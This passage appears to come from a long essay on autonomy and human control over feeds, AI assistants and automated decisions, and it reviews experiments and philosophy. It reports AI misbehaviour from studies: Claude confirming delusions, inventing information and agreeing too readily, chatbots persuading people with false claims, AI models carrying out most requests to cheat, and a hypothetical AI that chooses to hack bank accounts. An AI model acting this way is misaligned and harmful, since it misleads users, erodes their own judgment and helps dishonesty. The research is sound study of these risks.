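One difficulty is that outside influences can shape a person's approval of her desires as well as the desires themselves. Suppose a feed has led a teenager to want attention from strangers and to approve of wanting it. She passes Frankfurt's test, and Frankfurt accepted this because he thought it didn't matter how a person came to have her desires. Other philosophers, such as John Christman, think it does matter. On Christman's view, a desire is a person's own only if she would not reject it after learning how she came to have it. This is a better test for feeds and AI advice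 because it depends on what she would think if she knew what had influenced her.

Frankfurt would also have disputed the condition about alternatives. In a 1969 paper he imagined a man who does something for his own reasons, unaware that somebody else would have forced him to do it if he had hesitated. The man could not have done otherwise, but he still seems responsible. That may be right about responsibility for a single act, but control over one's life requires alternatives, because circumstances change and a person with only one option cannot change her plans in response.

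### Influence and manipulation

Influence alone doesn't stop a choice from being one's own, since, as Verbeek argued, nobody has ever chosen free of all influences. Some influences make choices better. A person who quits smoking after her doctor describes the risks has chosen with more awareness than before. The woman who drives by navigation app probably meets all three conditions on an ordinary day. She knows that the app picks her route, she can leave that route, and if asked, she would say she was happy to follow it.

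An influence threatens choice more if it depends on going unnoticed. A doctor's warning about smoking still works when the smoker knows the doctor is trying to persuade her. A shop that pays to come first in search results may lose customers once they know about the payment. It is therefore useful to test whether an influence still works after people are told about it. Passing this test isn't enough to show that people are in control, because a gambler can know exactly how a slot machine keeps her playing and still be unable to stop.

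### Meaningful human control

The three conditions concern a person's choice. Philosophers use a related idea, meaningful human control, for systems that act on people's behalf. The phrase comes from debates about weapons that select their own targets. Many governments and campaigners agreed that humans should keep meaningful control over such weapons, but not on what this meant. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

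They set two requirements, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. A weapon that keeps firing after soldiers have raised a white flag fails this requirement because it does not respond to the strong reason the people responsible had to stop. Tracing means that one can trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold her responsible for it.

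A system can meet these requirements without anyone pressing a button, as a well-designed lift can with no operator inside. Conversely, a soldier who has two seconds to approve each target from a blurred image presses the button every time, but his reasons make almost no difference to what happens.

It also matters whose reasons the system tracks. If a feed responds closely to its owner's wish for more viewing time and its engineers understand it well, the company has a good deal of control over the feed, but that doesn't make the users' choices more their own. If the users' wellbeing is one of the relevant reasons, a feed that ignores it also fails the tracking requirement.

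### How much phone use people would take back

Researchers can measure something like the conflict of Frankfurt's reluctant addict in social media users. Many people say they spend more time on social media than they would like, but they may say so because it sounds respectable. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied what people do when they are given a way to limit their own use. In 2020 they recruited roughly 2,000 American adults and recorded their use of six popular apps or kinds of app, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube.

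Researchers gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their own future app use. Nobody paid these participants to cut down, and someone with no self-control problem would have had no reason to use the tool. Yet their use fell on average by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Other participants, who were paid to cut down for three weeks, reduced their use by more than a third. Their use stayed somewhat lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that using the apps is partly a habit. The researchers also found that people gave little thought to how habits form and only partly foresaw their own lapses.

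Allcott and colleagues put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This figure depends on the model's assumptions about temptation and foresight, so it is less certain than the observed fall in use. The study did not cover TikTok, and the pandemic may have changed how people used their phones in 2020. Brookings' *Digital addiction*, a 2026 brief by the same researchers, still puts the share at about one third.

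Someone who sets a limit for tomorrow is trying to decide which of her desires to act on, so the experiment comes close to testing which ones she endorses. It doesn't establish that her plan represents her better than her later behavior does. She may set a strict limit because a newspaper article made her feel guilty, then have a pleasant evening ignoring it. But if the estimate is roughly right, people act against their own plans for about a third of the time they spend on these apps. The estimate gives no reason to think they would regret the rest.

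### What ranking does to opinions

A feed could also influence what people think, which they would find harder to notice than an hour lost to scrolling. In the largest early test, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some users of Facebook and Instagram for three months during the 2020 American election. The study included more than 20,000 people on each platform. Those with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarization.

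Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching an algorithm off might not reveal the effects of switching it on. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one or the other for about seven weeks, without X's help. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed before the study.

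Those chronological users who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president favourably. On an index of all the policy and current-events questions, they moved by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), about enough to take someone from the middle of a group to its 55th percentile. Their party loyalties and their feelings towards the other party did not measurably change. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that such identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

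People who went the other way, from the ranked feed to the chronological one, showed no significant change in attitudes, which matches the Meta result. The algorithm promoted posts by conservative activists, and users began to follow some of these accounts and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. This may explain why turning it off did not change attitudes in either study. Among people who started on the chronological feed, almost 12% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8% of those who stayed.

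A user who returns to X's chronological feed has chosen a real alternative and now sees only posts from accounts she follows. The algorithm has still influenced which accounts those are, though she might well say she is back in charge. She probably knows that X ranks posts, because the setting is on her screen, but probably doesn't know that the ranking favours one side, so her awareness of it is of limited use.

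The chronological feed isn't neutral either, because it favours whoever posts most often. A person who starts reading a conservative newspaper may also change her views, and most people would still call the new views her own. The experiment shows that ranking can change opinions, but not that the new opinions are any less the users' own. The people whose opinions changed came from the minority who had chosen the chronological feed, so others might respond differently.

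A second experiment on X tested the effect of the order of posts. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which appeared in *Science* in 2025, describes a browser extension that intercepted a user's ranked feed, usually 35 posts at a time. Software picked out the political posts and scored them for hostility towards the other party and towards democratic norms. It then moved hostile posts up for some users and down for others. The study had 1,256 participants and ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Those who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The effects are small, but the experiment was short and changed only part of the feed.

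### Answers from an assistant

A feed influences people by selecting what they see. An AI assistant can also give them an answer, which they may accept in place of their own judgment. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting such an answer with little scrutiny. They contrast it with using AI like a calculator, where a person delegates a task but keeps thinking about the problem.

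They tested it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 359 people worked on seven such puzzles in a laboratory, and about two thirds of them could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a confident explanation.

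Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. They followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time.

| First experiment | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 80% figure probably overstates how common surrender was. More than half of the answers from people without a chatbot were wrong, so many of those who followed its wrong answers would have made a mistake anyway. The chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles. If this effect came only from the 52.8% of puzzles where people consulted it, accuracy on those puzzles fell by 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points. By this estimate, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they missed a puzzle they would otherwise have solved roughly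 a quarter of the time.

Deferring could also be a sensible policy. Let r be the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right. Having it available raises average accuracy as long as

71.0r + 31.5(1 − r) > 45.8, so r > 14.3 / 39.5, or about 36%

In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw says that using AI is often reasonable, but that the difficulty is knowing when it is helping someone think and when it is thinking for them.

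The participants did not seem to know this. Those with the chatbot were 11.7 points more confident in their answers than those without it, although it was wrong about half the time, and their confidence did not fall significantly when it gave more wrong answers. This is the study's best evidence that the awareness condition fails, because they knew they were consulting an AI but had little sense of how often it had misled them.

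Not everyone deferred to the chatbot. In the second experiment, with 485 people, about a third used it once or never, and they did no better or worse than people without it. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed difficult thinking were less likely to. In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned money for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the others. Shaw and Nave introduced the payment and the feedback together, so it isn't clear which helped.

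Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms them. But Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's. Both findings can be true, because people may trust an algorithm until they see it make an error. In most of the chatbot experiments, nobody told participants about the errors.

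In describing this research, Wharton Executive Education (2026) repeats the claim that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Experiments with seven puzzles cannot support a claim that broad. People solving a puzzle for a researcher have little at stake, and the answer doesn't depend on their values.

### When people ask what to do and what to feel

Values matter a great deal when someone asks an AI system whether to leave her husband. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of trouble in 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, so they had access to the data but also an interest in the result. To protect privacy, other Claude models read and rated the conversations.

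Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is worthless scrub, pressure her without her noticing into thinking that jobs should always come before nature, or draft a public comment that misstates her view, which she sends because she is short of time.

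The paper defines values as lasting principles, as opposed to passing preferences, so its definition is close to endorsement on reflection. It does not count all deference as disempowerment. A patient can follow her doctor's advice and still act on her own values.

A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers estimate that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. Severe cases of users handing over moral judgments or personal decisions were rarer. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1%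 of those on software development.

In some conversations, users asked for word-for-word scripts for romantic messages, including when to send them, and appeared to use them unchanged. In others, they asked who was right in a quarrel and accepted a verdict that their partner was "toxic". Users had mostly asked for this themselves. When Claude went wrong, it usually agreed too readily with what they already believed, and seldom invented something new.

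The researchers also looked for signs that harm had followed. They found that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and in ways that did not fit their values in 0.018%. The second group included people who had sent messages Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", much like the woman who apologised to her sister. Regret is imperfect evidence, since people also regret messages they wrote without help. But many who regretted a message would never have gone back to tell Claude, so the true rates are probably higher.

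In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Conversations in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs also scored above average. Those in which users had acted against their own values scored well below average, probably because many of these users already regretted what they did. A rating given at the time is therefore weak evidence of whether someone would endorse the conversation later, especially if they still believe what the AI told them.

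Companies use such ratings, or models trained to predict them, to improve their assistants. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's models of user preferences on artificial examples and found that it did not discourage disempowering answers or strongly encourage them. In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the assistant had changed or because different people were leaving ratings.

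### Persuasion by volume

Claude's users mostly sought agreement, but AI systems can also be used to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several such systems with skilled people. In four experiments, 6,923 participants held almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

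The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved participants' agreement 8.3 percentage points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the participants who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

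The AI systems' advantage apparently came from how much they wrote. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Persuasion also rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation. Other research supports this, although *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that studies disagree about whether tailoring messages to a person's character also helps.

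These participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, so persuasion by facts did not necessarily improve their choices as the doctor's warning does. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had made things up, and false claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones. Someone who changes her mind because of twenty claims, five of them false, has not had a fair chance to judge. She lacks awareness even if she knows that the other party wants to persuade her. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

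In September 2026, the researchers questioned people from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but a person might talk to an assistant every day, and nobody has yet measured the effect of that.

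### Approving a decision without making it

Organisations often answer worries about automated decisions by having a person approve them. An official who must approve or reject 200 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day, each with a recommendation from software, has less than two and a half minutes for each. If it takes twenty minutes to read a file properly, she can't be judging the cases and is mostly approving what the software recommended. European data protection law restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone, and regulators have warned that routine sign-off by an employee doesn't count as human involvement.

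Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself, limits how much more time would help. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described it in the 1990s in research on aircraft cockpits. Dratsch and colleagues tested it on 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists assessed breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists got about 80% of scans right when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Accuracy fell even though the radiologists had the training and authority to disagree and could see the evidence themselves.

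Comparing how often a reviewer rejects wrong recommendations with how often she rejects right ones shows how much judgment she adds. In the third of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who consulted the chatbot without payment or feedback rejected 20.0% of its wrong answers and 12.4% of its right ones, so they accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones. If a reviewer behaved like this with software that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, she would catch 20 of the 100 errors and throw out about 112 correct decisions. At the rates Shaw and Nave found with payment and feedback, she would catch about 42 errors and throw out 70 correct decisions. Officials reviewing real cases might do much better than people solving puzzles in an experiment. But an employer who has never measured these rates doesn't know whether the reviewer is deciding anything, or even whether she does more good than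 harm.

Some designs keep people's judgment active. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. People using these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they also liked the designs less. Together with the ratings of Claude, this suggests that a company guided by what its users enjoy will tend to make it easier to defer to AI. A hospital or a court can require a less comfortable design because it doesn't have to compete for its employees' attention.

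On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a final approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. An official who signs off on software's decisions might have more influence if she spent her day examining twenty random cases and could have the software changed when she found a pattern of errors. She would sign fewer decisions, but the system would respond to her reasons, and one could trace its errors to someone who had been in a position to understand them.

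### What the experiments leave untested

| Study | Awareness | Real alternatives | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues | Whether people foresee their own lapses | What people do with a tool for limiting use | Partly, through the limits they set |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Not tested | Whether leaving the ranked feed undoes its effect | Not tested |
| *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
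| Shaw and Nave | Whether confidence matches accuracy | People could ignore the chatbot | Not tested |
| Sharma and colleagues | Partly, through false beliefs | Not tested | Partly, through regret |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Whether people notice false claims | Not tested | Not tested |

The evidence is strongest on awareness, and it shows that people are often unaware of how they are being influenced. In most of these studies they had real alternatives, since they could close the app or ignore the advice. The difficulty of leaving a platform that all one's friends use is a separate problem, which the students who felt trapped on Instagram faced. None of the studies fully tests endorsement, because participants were never told how a feed or an assistant had influenced them and then asked whether they stood by what they had come to think or do.

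At the end of an experiment like the one on X, researchers could fairly easily show each participant which accounts the algorithm had promoted and how opinions had shifted among people who switched to it. They could then ask about Trump and Ukraine again. If most people kept their new opinions, the feed would look more like a newspaper that had given them something to think about. If many returned to their old opinions, they had probably held the new ones only because they didn't know where those opinions came from. Many people changing back would be stronger evidence than many keeping their new opinions, because people like to defend opinions they have already expressed.

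## What changes when people describe technology as the agent

The way people talk about technology may influence what they do about it. In *Technology*, the American historian Leo Marx (2010) considers a typical sentence from a history book, in which the cotton-picking machine transforms farming in the South and sets off the migration of Black farm workers to northern cities. The machine is the subject of the verbs, as if it had started the migration by itself. The sentence leaves out the landowners who bought the machines and no longer wanted tenants, and the northern factories that were hiring. It also gets the order of events wrong, because the migration began around 1910, about thirty years before farmers could buy a picking machine that worked well.

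Agent framing means describing a technology as the one that acts or decides while people merely respond. Marx calls "technology" a hazardous concept because he thinks this framing "relieves the citizenry of onerous decision-making obligations" and leaves people feeling politically powerless. His argument implies that when people describe technology as the agent, they lose sight of those who own and direct it, and so hold them less responsible. Fewer people would then try to change what happens, because they see nobody to blame or persuade, and technology would develop as people predicted. The evidence is much better for the shift in responsibility than for the other steps.

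### How the people drop out of sight

Before 1900, Americans rarely used the word "technology" and spoke instead of machines or the mechanic arts. Marx argues that these words no longer fitted once inventions had grown into large systems. The car industry needs engines, but also assembly lines, shareholders, dealers, roads and oil, and nobody can say exactly where it ends and the rest of society begins. "Technology" is vague enough to cover all of this. But in everyday use it brings to mind the most visible object, the car, rather than the people who decide what to do with it. In *Democratic Rationalization*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg counts corporate and military leaders and the professional associations of doctors and engineers among those in charge. He thinks they have far more say than governments over how cities grow and which innovations people get.

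Marx's history casts some doubt on how much the word "technology" matters. Benjamin Franklin and other American revolutionaries valued inventions as a means to a freer and more just society. But in 1847, when Senator Daniel Webster spoke at the opening of a new stretch of railway, he treated the railway itself as progress. Marx points out that Webster's main supporters were factory owners, merchants and financiers. Webster spoke more than eighty years before the word came into popular use in the 1930s, so people can lose sight of political choices without it. Perhaps the word strengthened an existing habit, but that is hard to test.

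Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, describe studies in which the psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky tested whether wording affects whom people remember and blame. Speakers of some languages usually name the person who caused an accident ("she broke the vase"), while speakers of others more often say that the vase broke. How often speakers name the person predicts how well they remember who did it. In another study, English speakers read about a woman who reached for a napkin. Some read that she toppled a candle and set fire to the tablecloth, while others read that the candle toppled and the tablecloth caught fire. The first group blamed her more and thought she should pay more. Another team later replicated this result.

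These studies are about one person and one accident. Nobody has shown in the same way that agent framing makes readers forget the company behind an AI system. Petersen and Almor asked participants to retell a story about an AI system. The retellings could have shown whether this happens, but Petersen and Almor used them only to exclude people who had not taken in the story.

### Who gets the credit and the blame

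In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait for $432,500, more than forty times its estimate, after announcing that the portrait was not the product of a human mind. A Paris art collective called Obvious had selected the image from a program's output and printed it. Obvious received all the money, although other people had invented the methods behind the program and the collective had apparently reused code that a 19-year-old artist, Robbie Barrat, had put online.

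*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment based on this case. Some participants read that an artist had used an AI system as a tool to make a picture, and others read that the AI was an artist. In some versions the picture sold at a prestigious auction, while in others it broke copyright law and led to a fine. Participants then rated how responsible each party was and divided the $400,000 reward or fine among the humans.

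Those who read about an AI artist held the AI more responsible and the human artist less. They also held the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible, and gave that person a larger share of the money. In both versions the human artist still came first. Describing the AI as an agent moved some responsibility from the person who used the system to the person who built it, and somebody in Barrat's position might benefit from that. However, Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the second version not only described the AI in more human terms but also had it doing more by itself. Readers may therefore have given the human artist less credit because the artist really did less.

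A study by Petersen and Almor offers weak evidence that describing AI as an agent protects companies from blame. Their 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold, after which one person died. The two versions of the story described almost the same events and differed mainly in grammar. In the agent version, the chatbot tried to give good advice and made an error. In the other, a company had designed it to give good advice, and a dangerous recommendation came out. Petersen and Almor conclude that students who read the agent version held the company less responsible, but the average ratings do not show this. On a scale from 1 to 100, students rated the company's responsibility at 72 in the agent version and 69 in the other, and the AI's at 50 and 49. The conclusion comes from a statistical model that also includes each student's experience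 with AI, and the wording may have had opposite effects on students with little experience and those with more.

Three studies by the psychologist Minjoo Joo help explain why the results for companies differ. In one experiment from *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), people read about an AI system that unfairly put high-status staff first in line for Covid vaccines. Some read a version that named the AI Tay and described it as a tall man of thirty who liked hiking and had a dog. They blamed Tay more than others blamed the nameless program (3.0 against 2.4 on a seven-point scale), but they didn't blame the company less. In the scenario for another experiment, a children's video service showed a violent clip to a three-year-old, and participants divided responsibility by percentage. Giving the AI a name and a personality raised its share from 5.8% to 10.2% and lowered the company's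 from 29.5% to 23.2%.

If shares of blame must add up to 100%, participants can blame the AI more only by blaming someone else less. They added blame for the AI without reducing anyone else's when they could blame each party as much as they liked. The fall in the company's share was also only just significant, on a one-sided test, which could detect only a fall. Joo warns that companies could use AI as a scapegoat but urges caution in reading these results. In all three studies, people blamed the AI less than the company.

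What an AI system does seems to matter more than the words people use for it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. Participants rated the user's part in causing the losses at 82 out of 100 when the user had ordered the hacking, and at 51 when the user had only asked the system to make money and it chose hacking by itself. This is sensible, because the second user did less wrong. In a later study, a separate group read about a system with two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. They rated the part of the user who had only asked for money at 25. The user's request was the same, so naming more machine parts may be enough to make a person seem less important.

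Carro and Lagnado also added to the story a developer who had skipped the security tests. Participants rated the developer and the AI as about equally causal, even though the developer was further from the crime. Adding the developer hardly changed their ratings of the AI but lowered their ratings of the user. Participants seem to have filled Matthias's "responsibility gap" with another human.

There is direct evidence that describing AI as more like a person increases the blame it gets, and some evidence that this reduces the blame for its user. It is still unclear whether such descriptions also protect the company that built the system. The experiments may underestimate the effect, because researchers asked about the company by name, which reminded participants that it existed. Someone who reads in a newspaper that technology is changing our lives gets no such reminder. Researchers could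 check this by first asking readers an open question, such as who should have prevented the harm.

### Leaving the decision to the machine

Agent framing could also affect how responsible people feel for their own actions. The closest evidence comes from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). Participants all saw the same ten die rolls, which added up to 35, and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest person therefore earned 35 cents, while a liar could earn up to 60. Some participants reported the numbers themselves, and others had a simple program report for them.

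| How the numbers were reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| By the participant | about 95% |
| By a program that followed rules the participant wrote | about 75% |
| By a program trained on examples the participant chose | about 50% |
| By a program whose goal the participant set on a dial | about 15% |

The dial ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". People who wrote the rules had to state that a two should become a six, whereas people who turned the dial could get the extra money without spelling out a lie. The 15% figure may make people look more dishonest than they were, because anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as a cheat. But the results held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported numbers instead.

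Giving vague instructions probably did more harm than giving instructions to a machine. In another study, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or an AI system. About a quarter asked for cheating, at similar rates for humans and machines. In a similar experiment about taxes, people told the AI to declare 83% of their income and humans to declare 85%. But human agents often refused, even though refusing cost them money. They carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat fully, compared with about 60% to 95% for the AI models of the time.

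Köbis and colleagues found that people accept dishonest results more readily when they can leave the details to something else. They did not vary how they described the machine, so their experiments don't test agent framing, but such framing could serve as an excuse. For example, a landlord could tell a pricing program to maximise income and later say that the algorithm had set the rent.

### From blame to giving up

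Marx's argument also depends on people becoming passive, but people can blame a machine and still put pressure on those who run it. In 2020, as Joo recounts, Stanford's medical centre gave only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians a place in the first round of Covid vaccinations. Its leaders blamed a very complex algorithm. Some of the doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks" at a protest, and the leaders apologised.

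The communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow study what they call digital resignation, the passivity of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. In a 2015 survey of about 1,500 Americans by Turow, Draper and a colleague, 58% said both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had come to accept having little. In a 2019 essay, Draper and Turow argue that companies encourage this feeling, for instance with privacy policies full of jargon.

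Surveys about AI have had similar results. In an April 2025 Pew Research Center report, nearly six in ten American adults said they had little or no control over whether AI played a part in their lives, and more than half wanted more control. These answers are about people's own lives, so a woman who thinks she can't avoid AI at work may still believe that Congress could regulate it. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 72% of American voters preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. But neither survey measured whether people thought anyone could still change AI's course, and someone can want a slowdown without believing it is possible.

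Even if many people are resigned, the way they talk about technology may not be the reason. A person who has tried to use a website without accepting its terms knows that she has little say. If Feenberg is right about who holds power, her feeling is fairly accurate, and a new law would help her more than changing how she talks about technology. To show that describing technology as the agent makes people passive, researchers would have to vary the wording and then observe what people do, such as whether they sign a petition or write to their representative. None of the studies described here did this, so the claim that blaming technology leads people to give up is conjecture.

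Some evidence suggests that agent framing can also make people more active. Petersen and Almor mention research in which leaflets about a virus were more persuasive when their sentences made the virus the agent. In March 2023, an open letter warned that non-human minds might outsmart and replace us and asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. People can respond to an agent by protecting themselves, as they do when they lock their doors against burglars. The claim that AI will come whatever anyone decides seems more likely to make people passive. This claim often appears with agent framing but can be made without it. Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize defend it mainly by comparing humanity to a stream, which has no goals.

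### A warning from research on free will

Psychologists once thought they had shown that a belief of this kind changes behaviour. In 2008, Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler had 30 students read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick. Half read a part in which he denies that free will exists, and the rest read a neutral part. The students then did sums on a computer. They were told that a fault would make it show each answer unless they pressed the space bar. Those who had read that free will was an illusion let more answers appear. In a second experiment, people who had read statements in favour of determinism paid themselves more money for a test they marked themselves.

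Later research cast doubt on this result, which newspapers and philosophers had cited widely. It had seemed obvious, since someone who thinks she can't help what she does may not try very hard to be honest. A team that repeated the first experiment for a 2015 project to replicate 100 psychology studies did not find the effect. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues ran five more studies with a total of about 2,500 people and reported in 2020 that they had largely failed to reproduce the findings. Oliver Genschow and colleagues then combined 145 experiments and found that such texts weaken belief in free will. But once they allowed for small samples and unpublished results, they found no good evidence that the texts affect behaviour.

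Belief in free will is not the same as belief that society can steer technology, so these failures don't refute Marx. They do show that a plausible account of belief and behaviour can remain accepted for years on the evidence of two small experiments. Joo's study of the video service had 101 participants, and Petersen and Almor had 122, too few to rely much on either study alone. Reading one passage in a laboratory is also a mild experience. People who have heard for twenty years that technology decides everything might behave differently, but researchers can't randomly assign people to that experience.

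### How a prediction can come true

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described how a false rumour that a bank is about to fail can make the bank fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Some predictions about technology have worked in a similar way. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, which he later changed to every two years. Chip makers came to use his prediction as a schedule. Each company worked hard to meet it because it expected its rivals to do the same, so the prediction could help make itself true without anyone becoming passive.

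Claims that AI is inevitable could also affect what states do by changing what they expect of each other. In the earlier example of two rival states, if inspectors catch 60% of cheating in time, each state should keep the agreement only if it thinks the other is more than 67% likely to keep it. Suppose a government puts the chance at 70%, then lowers its estimate to 60% after reading a persuasive essay on why nobody can hold AI back. It now does better by cheating, so the essay has helped bring about the outcome it predicted. But if inspectors catch 90% of cheating, either estimate is high enough for the government to keep the agreement. Inevitability claims are therefore most dangerous where rivals cannot check on each other.

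Predictions can also lead people to prevent what was predicted. In the 1990s experts warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because their programs stored only the last two digits of the year. Companies and governments spent enormous sums on repairs, and little went wrong. It is unknown whether talk of inevitable AI works more like the bank rumour or like this warning. It may do both, by encouraging investors and alarming voters.

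### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known proposal for a different framing in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI is an agent in determining its own future. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They offer this view as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the coming decades and a recommendation about how to treat it.

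One reason Narayanan and Kapoor give is that a system's abilities matter less than the power people give it. A company can limit an AI system's access, monitor and audit it, and build in ways to stop it, as engineers do with other dangerous machinery. They also think that safety depends on the setting as much as on the system. A request for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so it may be safer to improve the filters that protect people's inboxes than to rely on the AI system to refuse. They worry that fear of superintelligent agents will lead governments to entrust AI to a few companies, which would concentrate power and make any failure worse.

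Narayanan restated the view in a talk to AI researchers in Seoul, which he published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He stressed that "normal" doesn't mean trivial. He expects changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but over decades. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric power. It took about 40 years to work out that electricity let them rearrange the whole factory around an assembly line, and to change training, hiring and labour law to match.

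He compared the office worker of the future to a crane operator, who lets the machine do the heavy lifting but remains in control. He also argued that people who expect AI to replace them will try to get rich quickly, while those who expect it to amplify their abilities will build up their skills. If the second group is right, the first will have wasted the best years for learning. This is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't show which group is right, because a belief can be good for morale even if it is false.

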